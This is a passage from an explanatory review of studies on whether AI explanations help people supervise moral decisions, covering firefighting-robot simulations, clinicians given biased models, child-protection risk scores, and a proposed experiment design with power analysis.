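- **Interaction.** The less autonomous robot never kept a decision above 3.5, so the scoring rules required no interventions. A participant who ignored the buttons completely would get full marks. This helps explain why interaction was the lowest component in only 1% of cases with that robot and 19% with the other, and it gives the less autonomous robot an advantage in the comparison of control scores. The rules also penalise people for taking back decisions with low sensitivity. Two of the five experts had said that such needless interventions matter little compared with missed ones.
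- **Operational control.** This component includes time pressure and discomfort, both of which can increase when someone takes on more decisions. A person who accepts more responsibility can end up with a lower control score.
- **Responsibility.** The researchers averaged two ratings, one of the participant's own responsibility and one of the robot's. Unless they reversed the second, which they don't mention, someone who takes full responsibility and assigns the robot none would score 0.5, while someone who holds both fully responsible would score 1.

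### Whether people supervised better

Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people "take on greater moral responsibility" when agents explain potential consequences, and they recommend this type of explanation for dynamic task allocation. They observed that people took back more decisions, but the recommendation depends on several further inferences.

The robots' software calculated the feature contributions with SHAP, a standard method for feature attribution, but the researchers wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment. They had designed the simulation, so they knew that putting out a fire first was sometimes followed by iron falling from the roof and blocking the exit, and that evacuating first was sometimes followed by the fire spreading. These consequences are probably better than a real robot's forecasts would be. The experiment therefore shows what well-informed forecasts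 can do, and a robot that has to produce its own may do worse.

**The two types of explanation also covered different subjects.** The feature contributions explained why the robot considered a decision sensitive, and so why it kept the decision or passed it on. The explanations of consequences described only the options. Fidelity can't be why these worked, because they didn't report what produced the robot's allocation. The simplest account is that people become more careful when reminded that someone may get hurt. If so, a fixed warning about possible deaths might have worked nearly as well, and the experiment had no group that could rule this out.

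Verhagen and colleagues have a more favourable account, in which seeing consequences reminds people of their responsibility for what happens next and gives them the knowledge they need to be responsible. They cite interviews with 22 of the participants. People who had seen consequences mentioned human control and responsibility five times as a reason for taking decisions back. But people who had seen feature contributions mentioned it four times, and those who had seen neither never did. The numbers are small, so this is at most weak evidence that either type of explanation can bring responsibility to mind.

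**More overriding does not necessarily mean better decisions.** With every type of explanation, most participants rescued all the victims, and the share rescued did not differ significantly between types. The researchers had deliberately made the tasks achievable, because large differences in success could have affected trust. That was a reasonable choice for studying trust, but it left little room for better decisions to produce better results. Participants also never had to face having sent colleagues to their deaths, because the firefighters abandoned the job if conditions were too dangerous.

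The extra interventions seemed to cluster among the more sensitive decisions, which is the best evidence that supervision improved. A fire brigade worried about its robots making moral decisions unnoticed would therefore have some reason to prefer consequence explanations, but less reason if its supervisors were already overloaded.

Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified real firefighting and that their participants were mostly young and highly educated. They reply that meeting participants in person kept them more engaged than online studies often do, and that controlled experiments produce results others can check in practice. Both points are fair, but firefighters may still react differently because they already know that a roof can collapse. Explaining consequences might tell them little new, or it might be the only type of explanation they have time for.

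The researchers also suggest training could help people cope with the extra work that consequence explanations seem to cause, but doubt it would do much for people who get feature contributions. They didn't test either idea. Verhagen words the findings a little more carefully in the summary of the 2026 dissertation, using "suggest" where the paper uses "demonstrate". The dissertation then turns to TEAMS, a system for working with a real firefighting robot.

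### Five student experiments

In 2024, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology, supervised by Verhagen and Tielman, ran smaller experiments with a version of the same simulation. Each experiment had 40 participants. Half saw the chart of feature contributions, and the other half saw something different. None of the five experiments tested consequences.

*Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots* (Pietroianu, 2024) presented the same information as text. *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent* (Pandeva, 2024) tested *global* explanations, which describe how the robot behaves in general instead of explaining one decision. *How do adaptive explanations that become more abstract over time* (Ibanez, 2024) gave less detail each time a type of decision recurred. *The influence of robot explanations on human-robot teamwork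 for firefighting* (Wu, 2024) added a contrastive explanation that listed which changes in the situation would have led to the opposite allocation. *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024) showed the chart only when participants asked for it.

| Thesis | Change to the chart | Share of allocations overruled (changed version, chart) | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
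| Pietroianu | Text instead | 8%, 6% (no test) | Higher average trust and satisfaction (no test) |
| Pandeva | General rules | No significant difference | No significant difference in trust or satisfaction |
| Ibanez | Less detail over time | 3%, 6% (not significant) | No significant difference in trust or satisfaction |
| Wu | Contrast added | 2%, 6% (not significant) | More trust in the robot's ability (p = 0.029) |
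| Negrilă | Only on request | – | No significant difference in trust or satisfaction |

These results are weak evidence because the groups were small and people rarely intervened. In Pietroianu's experiment, at least half of each group never overruled the robot, so it would have been hard to detect whether an explanation made people more passive. The people who read text were also better educated and more inclined to trust technology than those who saw the chart, which could account for their higher trust in the robot.

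The significant result in Wu's thesis is weaker than it looks. Wu expected contrastive explanations to increase trust and seems to have tested only for an increase. A rough test for a change in either direction, based on the reported averages, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The same test gives a similar p-value for the drop in satisfaction from 3.89 to 3.59 out of 5, which Wu reports as not significant with a p-value of 0.97. Contrastive explanations may therefore have made people trust the robot's ability slightly more and like its explanations slightly less, but the evidence for both is borderline.

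The five theses aren't independent either, because the students apparently shared a single comparison group of 20 people, who saw the chart. Several theses report the same or nearly the same averages for this group, and Pietroianu mentions collecting its data first for use in other studies. If those 20 people happened to intervene unusually often, several of the alternatives would look as if they made people more passive.

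The theses are more useful for their lessons about design. One of Pandeva's general rules, for a decision that the robot passed to the participant, was that such situations exceed the limit in 30.77% of cases. That is accurate, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the robot was asking for help at all. Ibanez suspected that the chart was already so informative that no alternative could improve on it, and suggested comparing the alternatives with messages that had no chart. Verhagen and colleagues included a group without the chart in 2025, and it left the robots' allocations unchanged about as often as the group with the chart did, with average ranks of 80 and 78.

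## Field studies and systems in use

Participants in the firefighting and triage simulations were not accountable for real deaths. Researchers have also studied agents in settings closer to real work, with military cadets, hospital clinicians, child-protection workers and people operating a physical robot. The few of these studies that compare types of explanation do not involve live decisions.

### Three months with an adviser

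*Robots in the moral loop* studied 62 US military cadets, randomly assigning 21 to a human adviser and 41 to a robot. For three months, as part of a strategic studies course, the adviser helped them with simulated command tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

Each cadet then answered a written dilemma about a war, choosing among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from one in which all the soldiers die and all the civilians live, with about 6 million deaths, to one in which all the civilians die, with about 4 million. After a first choice, the cadets read their adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths and chose again. They then read a recommendation to minimise civilian deaths instead, and chose a third time.

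Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the second. The first recommendation changed the answers of 49% of the cadets advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human. The researchers conclude that robots can influence moral decisions as effectively as people, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

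The researchers call the second change a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own norms. That may be right, but cadets who simply followed the latest recommendation would have produced much the same pattern, because at least half had started on the side of protecting civilians and everyone got the two recommendations in the same order. The researchers also say that nearly half of the 30 integrated the new advice and changed their stance lastingly. But of the 20 cadets in the whole study whose final answer differed from their original one, 19 had moved towards protecting civilians and only one towards fewer deaths overall, so the first recommendation had almost no lasting effect.

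The study did not vary the type of explanation. Each recommendation came with its own aim, so the advice and its reason changed together. In the robot group, the share of cadets who cited the total number of deaths as their reason fell from 49% to 22% after the second recommendation, while the share who cited protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Fewer than one in ten said they were just following the adviser. People can apparently find a sincere reason for whichever option an adviser has just recommended, which matters for researchers who ask supervisors to justify their decisions.

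It's unclear what the three months contributed, because the study had no group that first met the adviser at the dilemma. People in laboratory studies also shift after a single message from a chatbot. One cadet with a human adviser couldn't remember who the adviser was. The teamwork took place in a realistic setting, but the moral decision was a written case.

### Clinicians and biased models

In medicine, regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians catch a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged the likely causes. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, and the model was deliberately biased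 in three of the six. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely for anyone aged 80 or over. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the model.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm from biased models. That conclusion is a little too firm, because the 95% confidence interval for the heatmaps' benefit runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heatmaps could have lowered accuracy slightly further or recovered more than half of what was lost, but they almost certainly didn't recover all of it.

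A heatmap can mark the right evidence of a model's fault and still leave the hardest inference to the user. In an example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap marks bones, whose density indicates age, and not the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient, who didn't have it. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is responding to age, which is harder than seeing that snow is not part of a wolf.

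This study compared one explanation type with no explanation, using recorded cases that each had a correct diagnosis. It is relevant to moral decisions because a model that treats age as a disease can harm a whole group of patients. But the study tested whether clinicians catch factual errors, not whether they catch questionable priorities.

Other clinical results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another, 118 participants who weren't clinicians understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two kinds of feature attribution. *Explainable AI decision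 support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also compared several techniques, but all the advice was correct, so the study couldn't show which technique helps people reject bad advice.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links over-reliance to reassuring explanations and to time pressure. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reports that whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI had the most consistent effects. A hospital with a limited budget should probably fix a biased model before refining its explanations.

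Newer randomised studies mostly vary something other than the type of explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared physicians who had an AI assistant with those who had none. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, either a white man or a Black woman, and asked them to propose treatment before and after AI advice. This design is useful for moral questions because researchers can detect unequal treatment of patients with the same complaint without deciding which treatment was best.

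Of the clinical studies, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) varied AI information most widely. It is about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers first watched six intensive care teams at work, then had 25 physicians think aloud about four difficult recorded cases, three of them with AI. Different interfaces showed the physicians information such as a patient's unusual features, the risk under a chosen treatment, what other clinicians had done for similar patients, or a plain recommendation.

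For one patient, every interface that mentioned a treatment plan mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these interfaces, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine of them did. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. The samples are small (a rough test gives a p-value of about 0.07), but Sivaraman and colleagues observed that mentioning a plan could prompt physicians to consider it regardless of the AI's advice about it. This fits the suspicion that the consequence explanations in the firefighting experiment worked mainly by bringing possible harm to mind.

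### Risk scores in child protection

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and can't investigate them all. A child goes on suffering if they miss a real case, but investigating a harmless one may frighten a family and damage the parents' standing. Deciding whom to investigate is therefore a moral allocation problem much like triage.

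*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial on live decisions of this kind in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and had to agree unanimously on a response. For a random set of households, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency. The likelihood was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20.

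The workers knew what information went into the score and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular child's score was high or low. They wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). This is impressive for a tool that only displayed a number. However, the p-value is borderline, and the researchers preregistered the index's components but not how to combine them.

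The teams investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so they did not get this result by following the score. They seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards.

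Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new in the report. The teams' notes offer some support, since workers with the score more often used words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (p = 0.039), and words about siblings and custody (p = 0.059). The researchers chose these word lists themselves, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

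The trial didn't vary explanation types, so it doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary. The workers knew how the tool worked in general, which is close to a global explanation. Before the trial, they had also trained on examples in which the score should not decide the matter. For instance, the law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, whatever the child's score or history. A child with a long history should not be investigated if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. For these workers, knowing how the tool typically behaves and what it doesn't account for may have been enough.

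Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score for child welfare cases. They designed five interfaces to explain the score and ran user studies with 13 experts and 12 non-experts. They concluded that feature attributions were the most useful type of explanation. This makes sense because feature attributions match how the workers already reason. The researchers had seen teams spend much of their five to ten minutes on each case weighing factors that raise or lower the risk. But the evidence comes from interviews and user studies, not live decisions, so it doesn't show that the explanations would make children safer.

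Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a worse experience with a related tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare (2023)* reports earlier research in which they got very little information about how the tool worked. They considered it unreliable because it behaved unexpectedly, and they made a collaborative "game" of finding out more about it. People who get no explanation may well invent one, and nobody checks the fidelity of an explanation that colleagues work out among themselves.

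The organisation also put more weight on the score in Allegheny. Its guidelines strongly encouraged workers to investigate the highest-scoring cases, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop (2020)*, which studied decisions made there when scores were wrong. Grimon and Mills cite that paper among studies in which experts used other information to partly correct an algorithm's biases. Workers in the Colorado trial faced no professional repercussions for ignoring the tool. An override that is routine in one office can therefore be risky in another. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* adds that agencies may be under political pressure to adopt such tools. If a manager expects workers to agree with the tool, an explanation that gives them good grounds to disagree will have little effect.

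### A robot that explains where it wants to go

Firefighters told Verhagen they wanted robots to navigate more independently but still wanted to make the decisions themselves. This led to TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), in which the robot proposes three destinations, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there. A radar chart explains the proposals by comparing the three best and three worst destinations on factors such as travel time and distance to victims, so it combines feature attribution with a contrast.

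TEAMS is not yet a system in use. Verhagen tested it on a small research robot in a room with cardboard boxes for walls and waste bins for victims, and compared it with steering by joystick. The explanation stayed the same throughout. Three sets of people judged the two systems:

| | Number | What they did | Which system they favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | Operated both | TEAMS, on the whole |
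| Lay viewers | 26 | Watched videos of both | Joystick |
| Firefighting expert | 1 | Watched the same videos | TEAMS, with an option to take manual control |

The participants crashed less with TEAMS than with a joystick (a median of 0.5 times, compared with 3), but found only 33% of the victims, compared with 75%. They mostly valued TEAMS, even though they found fewer victims with it. Four participants are too few to establish a difference in performance, and more practice might have removed it, but a fire brigade would want to know about it before relying on the participants' approval. Two of the four also said they hardly used the radar chart.

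The lay viewers thought TEAMS involved more work and was harder to use. Verhagen concludes that watching videos is a poor substitute for taking part when people without expertise evaluate teamwork. This is plausible, since viewers can't feel how awkward the joystick is, and one said the operator had made it look easy. The expert watched the same videos and disagreed with the lay viewers, probably because he had operated firefighting robots himself. His disagreement is a reason to prefer experienced judges, although the evidence comes from only one person.

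The expert also raised a moral point. TEAMS treats destinations near victims as more attractive, but he said that a team might sometimes leave victims for the moment and map the whole building first. The chart shows how far each destination is from a victim, but not that somebody decided how much that distance should count, or that a commander might reasonably decide otherwise.

### Comparing field evidence with the simulations

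The child-protection trial is the only one of the main studies in which participants' decisions affected real people, and its researchers did not compare explanations:

| Study | Live decisions | Main comparison | Explanation types compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robots in the moral loop* | No | Human or robot adviser | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No | Heatmap or none | No |
| Sivaraman and colleagues | No | Seven AI interfaces | Yes |
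| Grimon and Mills | Yes | Score or none | No |
| Zytek and colleagues | No | Five interfaces | Yes |
| Verhagen, on TEAMS | No | Proposed destinations or joystick | No |

In the field studies, as in the simulations, people could value an explanation, or the system that provided it, without benefiting much from it. The field evidence also supports the triage professionals' preference for agents that advise and leave the decision to people, since the child-protection tool worked that way.

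The two kinds of evidence conflict on how people respond to disagreement with an agent. Many triage professionals deferred to an agent whose advice they wrongly thought reflected other doctors' views, whereas the child-protection teams used their score without deferring to it. One likely reason is that the social workers knew the score did not take the new allegation into account. If so, telling people what an agent leaves out could matter more than explaining its individual decisions, though none of these studies tested that directly.

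The time available for explanations also differs. One person facing a growing queue left most triage explanations unread. In the Colorado trial, one team member looked up the score and read it out while others took notes and discussed the case. The intensive care teams that Sivaraman and colleagues observed had four to ten members and typically reviewed five to ten patients in two hours. Simulations with a single supervisor may therefore underestimate how much teams would use explanations when they have time for discussion. These simulations are a better guide to firefighting, which doesn't allow that time.

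Field researchers know too little about what people read. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded when physicians engaged with each piece of AI information, but a score in a team's notes shows only that somebody looked it up. Readers can't tell from Jabbour and colleagues' accuracy figures whether clinicians misread the heatmap or ignored it, and the two problems need different solutions.

Real accountability is the hardest thing to simulate, and field researchers have mostly not measured it either. Social workers who decide against a visit may later have to explain that decision to a supervisor or a court. Grimon and Mills could use hospital records to follow what happened to the children, which no simulation allows. But those records can't show whether the workers felt responsible for the decision or could have explained to a family why an investigator did or didn't come.

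## What an adequate test would require

None of the studies so far had people make realistic moral decisions with an agent, varied only the type of explanation, and recorded what people read. Their limitations suggest what a better test would need:

| Study | Limitation | What a new test needs |
|---|---|---|
| van der Waa and colleagues | The mix of explanations changed with the team design | One team design for everyone |
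| van der Waa and colleagues | Only participants' own word for what they read | A log of every explanation opened |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Software calculated the feature contributions, but researchers wrote the consequences | One calculation behind every explanation |
| Verhagen and colleagues | People took back more decisions, but perhaps not the right ones | Known errors mixed with sound decisions |
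| Verhagen and colleagues | 24 people per explanation | Larger groups |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues | One nurse set the standard without knowing which beds were free | A panel that sees the whole situation and can disagree |

### An example experiment

The experiment described here is this reference's own construction. Nobody has run it, and its cases and figures are invented.

Participants play a doctor in a simulated hospital. In each case, two patients need the one free intensive care bed, and an agent recommends who should get it. The doctor can accept the recommendation, choose the other patient or draw lots, while patients in the queue get sicker. Drawing lots is an option because *Robots in the moral loop* criticises earlier research for using dilemmas with only two choices. The agent only gives advice, so every participant decides every case.

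The agent estimates how many percentage points the intensive care bed would add to each patient's chance of survival. It then adds 5 points for any personal factor it is set to favour. Suppose patient A has an 80% chance of surviving in intensive care and 55% on the ward, a gain of 25 points. Patient B has 85% and 57%, a gain of 28 points. A has children, which is a factor the agent is set to favour, so A scores 30 to B's 28 and the agent recommends giving A the bed.

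Each participant belongs to one of five groups:

| Group | What participants can read besides the recommendation |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Uninformative text | "The agent assessed both patients with the hospital's procedure, compared the results and recommends the patient with the higher one." |
| Feature attribution | "Patient A: survival gain 25, children +5, total 30. Patient B: survival gain 28, children 0, total 28." |
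| Contrastive | "Patient A and not patient B, because A has children. If A had no children, the agent would have recommended B." |
| Consequence | "Bed to A: A has an 80% chance of surviving and B 57%. Bed to B: B has 85% and A 55%." |

The texts differ in length by only a few words. The last three accurately report parts of the same calculation, so accuracy can't explain any difference in their effects. However, they leave out different things. The consequence explanation lets a careful reader work out that choosing A slightly lowers the expected number of survivors, but it never mentions the children. There is no group for confidence explanations, because a record of how often the agent was right would need an agreed standard for being right.

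Including an uninformative explanation in the test shows how much of an explanation's effect comes from having something to read. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that comparing explanations only with no explanation is inadequate, because almost any explanation will make people more satisfied. In their chess experiment, one uninformative explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which players already knew because the agent had recommended the move.

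Shymanski et al. then had 189 people learn at what age hypothetical Americans should claim their Social Security pensions. People who had read informative explanations made smaller errors in a later test than those who had read uninformative ones (p = 0.0025). The two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference.

Uninformative text may also do harm. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), language models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations raised the models' stated confidence without making them more accurate, and a control text showed that the boost came from the presence of text, not its content. That is a good reason to include such a control, though doctors may not react as language models do.

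The firefighting experiment left open whether consequence explanations work only as reminders. Adding a sixth group that always read the same warning about possible deaths could test this, and would make the experiment a fifth larger.

### Planting factual errors and value errors

The agent should sometimes be wrong in ways the researchers know about. In a **factual error**, it misreads the patient's record. In a **value error**, it reads the record correctly but applies a priority that the participant rejects.

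The explanation "Children +5" can reveal either a factual error or a value error, while the consequence explanation hides both. If A's record lists no children, it is a factual error, and a doctor can catch it by checking the record. If A does have children but the doctor thinks parenthood shouldn't count, it is a value error, and checking the record will only confirm that the agent got its facts right.

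But suppose the agent has misread A's average symptoms as severe, so its 55% estimate of A's chance of survival on the ward is much too low. The consequence explanation shows that estimate, and a doctor who has just read that A's symptoms are average may question it. The contrastive explanation still mentions only the children.

Researchers could therefore make any type of explanation come out best by choosing errors that it mentions. To prevent this, they should decide on the list of errors before the study and spread them evenly over personal details, medical details and forecasts. The value errors should vary too. Some doctors may object to favouring parents, for instance, and others to letting a 3-point difference in survival decide who gets a bed.

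*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used separate tasks for facts and values. People ranked survival equipment, for which experts have a correct order, and discussed a self-driving car dilemma that has no correct solution. The advantage of putting both kinds of error into one triage task is that the same person faces them under the same time pressure.

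Each participant works through 64 cases, as many as in the triage study by Van den Bosch and colleagues. The first 16 have no agent, which shows what people decide without a recommendation. The other 48 consist of:

- 30 sound recommendations
- 6 factual errors
- 6 value errors
- 6 contested cases, in which informed people disagree about who should get the bed

Half the explanations of each type are worded plainly and half persuasively, with no added facts. A persuasive contrastive explanation might read, "The deciding point is clear: A is a parent, and B is not." According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. If participants reject 60% of bad recommendations when one type of explanation is worded plainly but only 40% when it is worded persuasively, a developer could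 easily misuse that type. Some sound recommendations also need persuasive explanations, or participants will learn that persuasive wording signals a bad recommendation.

### Scoring the decisions

Counting rejected recommendations isn't enough, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Verhagen and colleagues suggested classifying a supervisor's interventions with signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to react. Here a *hit* is a rejected error and a *false alarm* is a rejected sound recommendation. The usual measure of discrimination is:

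d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve.

| | Errors rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Consequence | 75% | 35% | 1.06 |

In these invented results, consequence explanations make people intervene much more often without making them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. The firefighting experiment could not rule out this possibility.

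The contested cases have no answer key, so a panel of, say, 12 clinicians and 12 patients or relatives could judge each one beforehand, knowing how many beds are free. Panelists should answer separately before any discussion, and researchers should report how the votes split, not just the majority's choice. A recommendation would count as sound only if nearly everyone in both groups accepted it.

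The panel could also record which value each choice expresses. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) similarly labelled choices in written triage scenarios as high or low on attributes such as risk aversion. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a decision-maker must choose whom to treat when a thief has the more serious injuries. Treating the thief first gives little weight to moral desert, and a researcher can record that without calling the choice right or wrong.

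Researchers can measure the agent's influence on contested cases by setting it to recommend A to half the participants in each group and B to the other half. If 70% choose A when the agent recommends A and 45% do when it recommends B, the recommendation moves choices by 25 percentage points. An explanation that increases this influence without helping people catch errors probably just makes the agent more persuasive.

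**Participants' own values** determine which recommendations count as value errors. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) confirmed in a larger sample that answers about kidney patients can be unstable, with 404 people changing their answer to a repeated case about 6–20% of the time on average. Researchers running the example experiment should therefore ask participants about their priorities on two separate days before the session and plant value errors only where both answers agree.

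Values can also change for good reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that some people came to use fewer factors in their decisions, while others seemed to vary at random. Asking people about their priorities again a week after the experiment would show whether any change lasted, but not whether the explanation had taught them something or merely persuaded them.

**Matched cases** test consistency. A participant who has said that gender shouldn't count might see two cases that are identical except that the patients' genders are swapped. The test also needs some exact repeats, to show how often people reverse a decision for no apparent reason. If participants reverse 15% of exact repeats and 20% of gender-swapped cases, gender may account for only the extra 5 points. Consistency is a limited measure, though, because a doctor who always follows the agent can be perfectly consistent.

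Researchers should separately report errors caught, influence on contested cases, agreement with stated values, and consistency. Combining them into one score would hide differences, as taking the lowest component did in the firefighting experiment.

### Recording what people read

In the first two rounds with the agent, participants have to click to open an explanation. The software records when they open it, how long it stays open and when they decide. In the last round, explanations appear automatically and the clock stops for 20 seconds. If an explanation helps only in the last round, people can use it but don't have the time or inclination to open it. If it doesn't help in the last round either, its content is probably the problem. Practice could also improve results in the last round, but it should also improve them in the groups without a real explanation.

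The main analysis should compare everyone in one group with everyone in another, whether or not they read any explanations. Doctors may open an explanation because they already suspect an error, so comparing those who opened one with those who didn't could make explanations look more useful than they are. Amitai and colleagues logged how often players asked to see an agent's guesses and found no correlation with performance or satisfaction. A low count doesn't necessarily mean low interest, since one person in their pilot deliberately saved the request button for when they needed it.

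Participants may have an explanation open without reading it. Asking them a few surprise questions about the last explanation, and using eye tracking with some participants, would help show whether they read it.

After the session, participants should explain some of their decisions as if to the family of the patient who didn't get the bed. Independent raters could check whether these accounts correctly describe the agent's part in the decision. Researchers could also borrow a question from *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which asked people who had disagreed with an AI whether their final answer felt entirely their own.

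### How many people

Statistical *power* is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the approximate number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, as with Hedges' g. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power.

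With 24 people per group, as in the firefighting experiment, a study has 80% power only if the standardized difference between groups (d) is at least about 0.8. It would detect a difference of 0.5 about 40% of the time and one of 0.3 less than 20%. If people's rates of catching errors have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, one type of explanation would have to raise the rate about 20 points more than another for a study of that size to detect the difference reliably.

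The example experiment involves six main comparisons: each explanation type with the uninformative text, and each type with the other two. A simple correction for making six comparisons divides the significance threshold by six, which requires larger groups. The numbers below include a small adjustment to the formula:

| d | Difference in errors caught | Per group, one comparison | Per group, six comparisons | Total for five groups, six comparisons |
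|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 points | 26 | 40 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 points | 64 | 99 | 495 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 points | 176 | 271 | 1,355 |

These numbers are large for the field. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a 2016 finding that user studies at a leading human-computer interaction conference had a median of 20 participants. But some recent studies come close. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) recruited 320 people for six groups, and *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) aimed for 150 per group to detect a difference of 0.35.

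A study needs even more people to show that an explanation exposes one kind of error better than the other. Suppose an explanation improves the detection of factual errors by 0.5 standard deviations and of value errors by 0.25. Detecting the 0.25 difference between these improvements takes about 250 people per group, if people's scores on the two kinds of error correlate at 0.5. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns that studies of such interactions can need 200 participants or more.

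In this test, showing each explanation type to a separate group is safer than showing everyone all the types. Someone who has just read about two patients' chances of dying may keep thinking about consequences when the next explanation lists only features. Separate groups require far more people, however, because participants don't serve as their own comparison.

### Why 1,000 decisions aren't 1,000 pieces of evidence

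Making each person decide more cases helps less than one might expect, because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, then N people who each make m decisions provide about as much information as this many independent decisions:

N × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Suppose 24 people make 26 decisions each and ρ is 0.2. Their 624 decisions provide only as much information as 624 ÷ 6 = 104 independent ones. More decisions from the same 24 people could never raise that number above 24 ÷ 0.2 = 120. An analysis that treats all 624 as independent will produce p-values that are much too small.

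A *multilevel model*, also called a mixed-effects model, deals with this by estimating how much people differ from one another. For the example experiment, a basic version would be:

Log-odds of rejecting the recommendation = group + kind of case + (group × kind of case) + person + case

The term in brackets shows whether an explanation helps more with some kinds of case, such as factual errors, than with others. The *person* term accounts for a participant's general tendency to reject recommendations, and the *case* term accounts for how readily people in general reject this particular one. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used models with both the person and case terms for the same reason.

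The statistical model needs a term for cases because the researchers could have written different ones. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that conclusions extend beyond the cases used only if the model treats those cases as a sample. If everyone saw the same six value errors, one badly written case could decide the result. It would be better to write roughly 60 errors of each kind and give each participant a random selection. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used this kind of mixed effect model with 678 texts and 14,789 human judgements.

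The formula for group sizes is only a starting point for such a design. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) explains how to estimate power by simulation. Researchers generate artificial data containing the effect they hope to find, fit the planned model, and repeat this many times. The estimated power is the share of runs that detect the effect. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 items. That advice is for reaction-time experiments with many repeated trials per person, so triage researchers shouldn't simply adopt it.

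### Experts, laypeople and those affected

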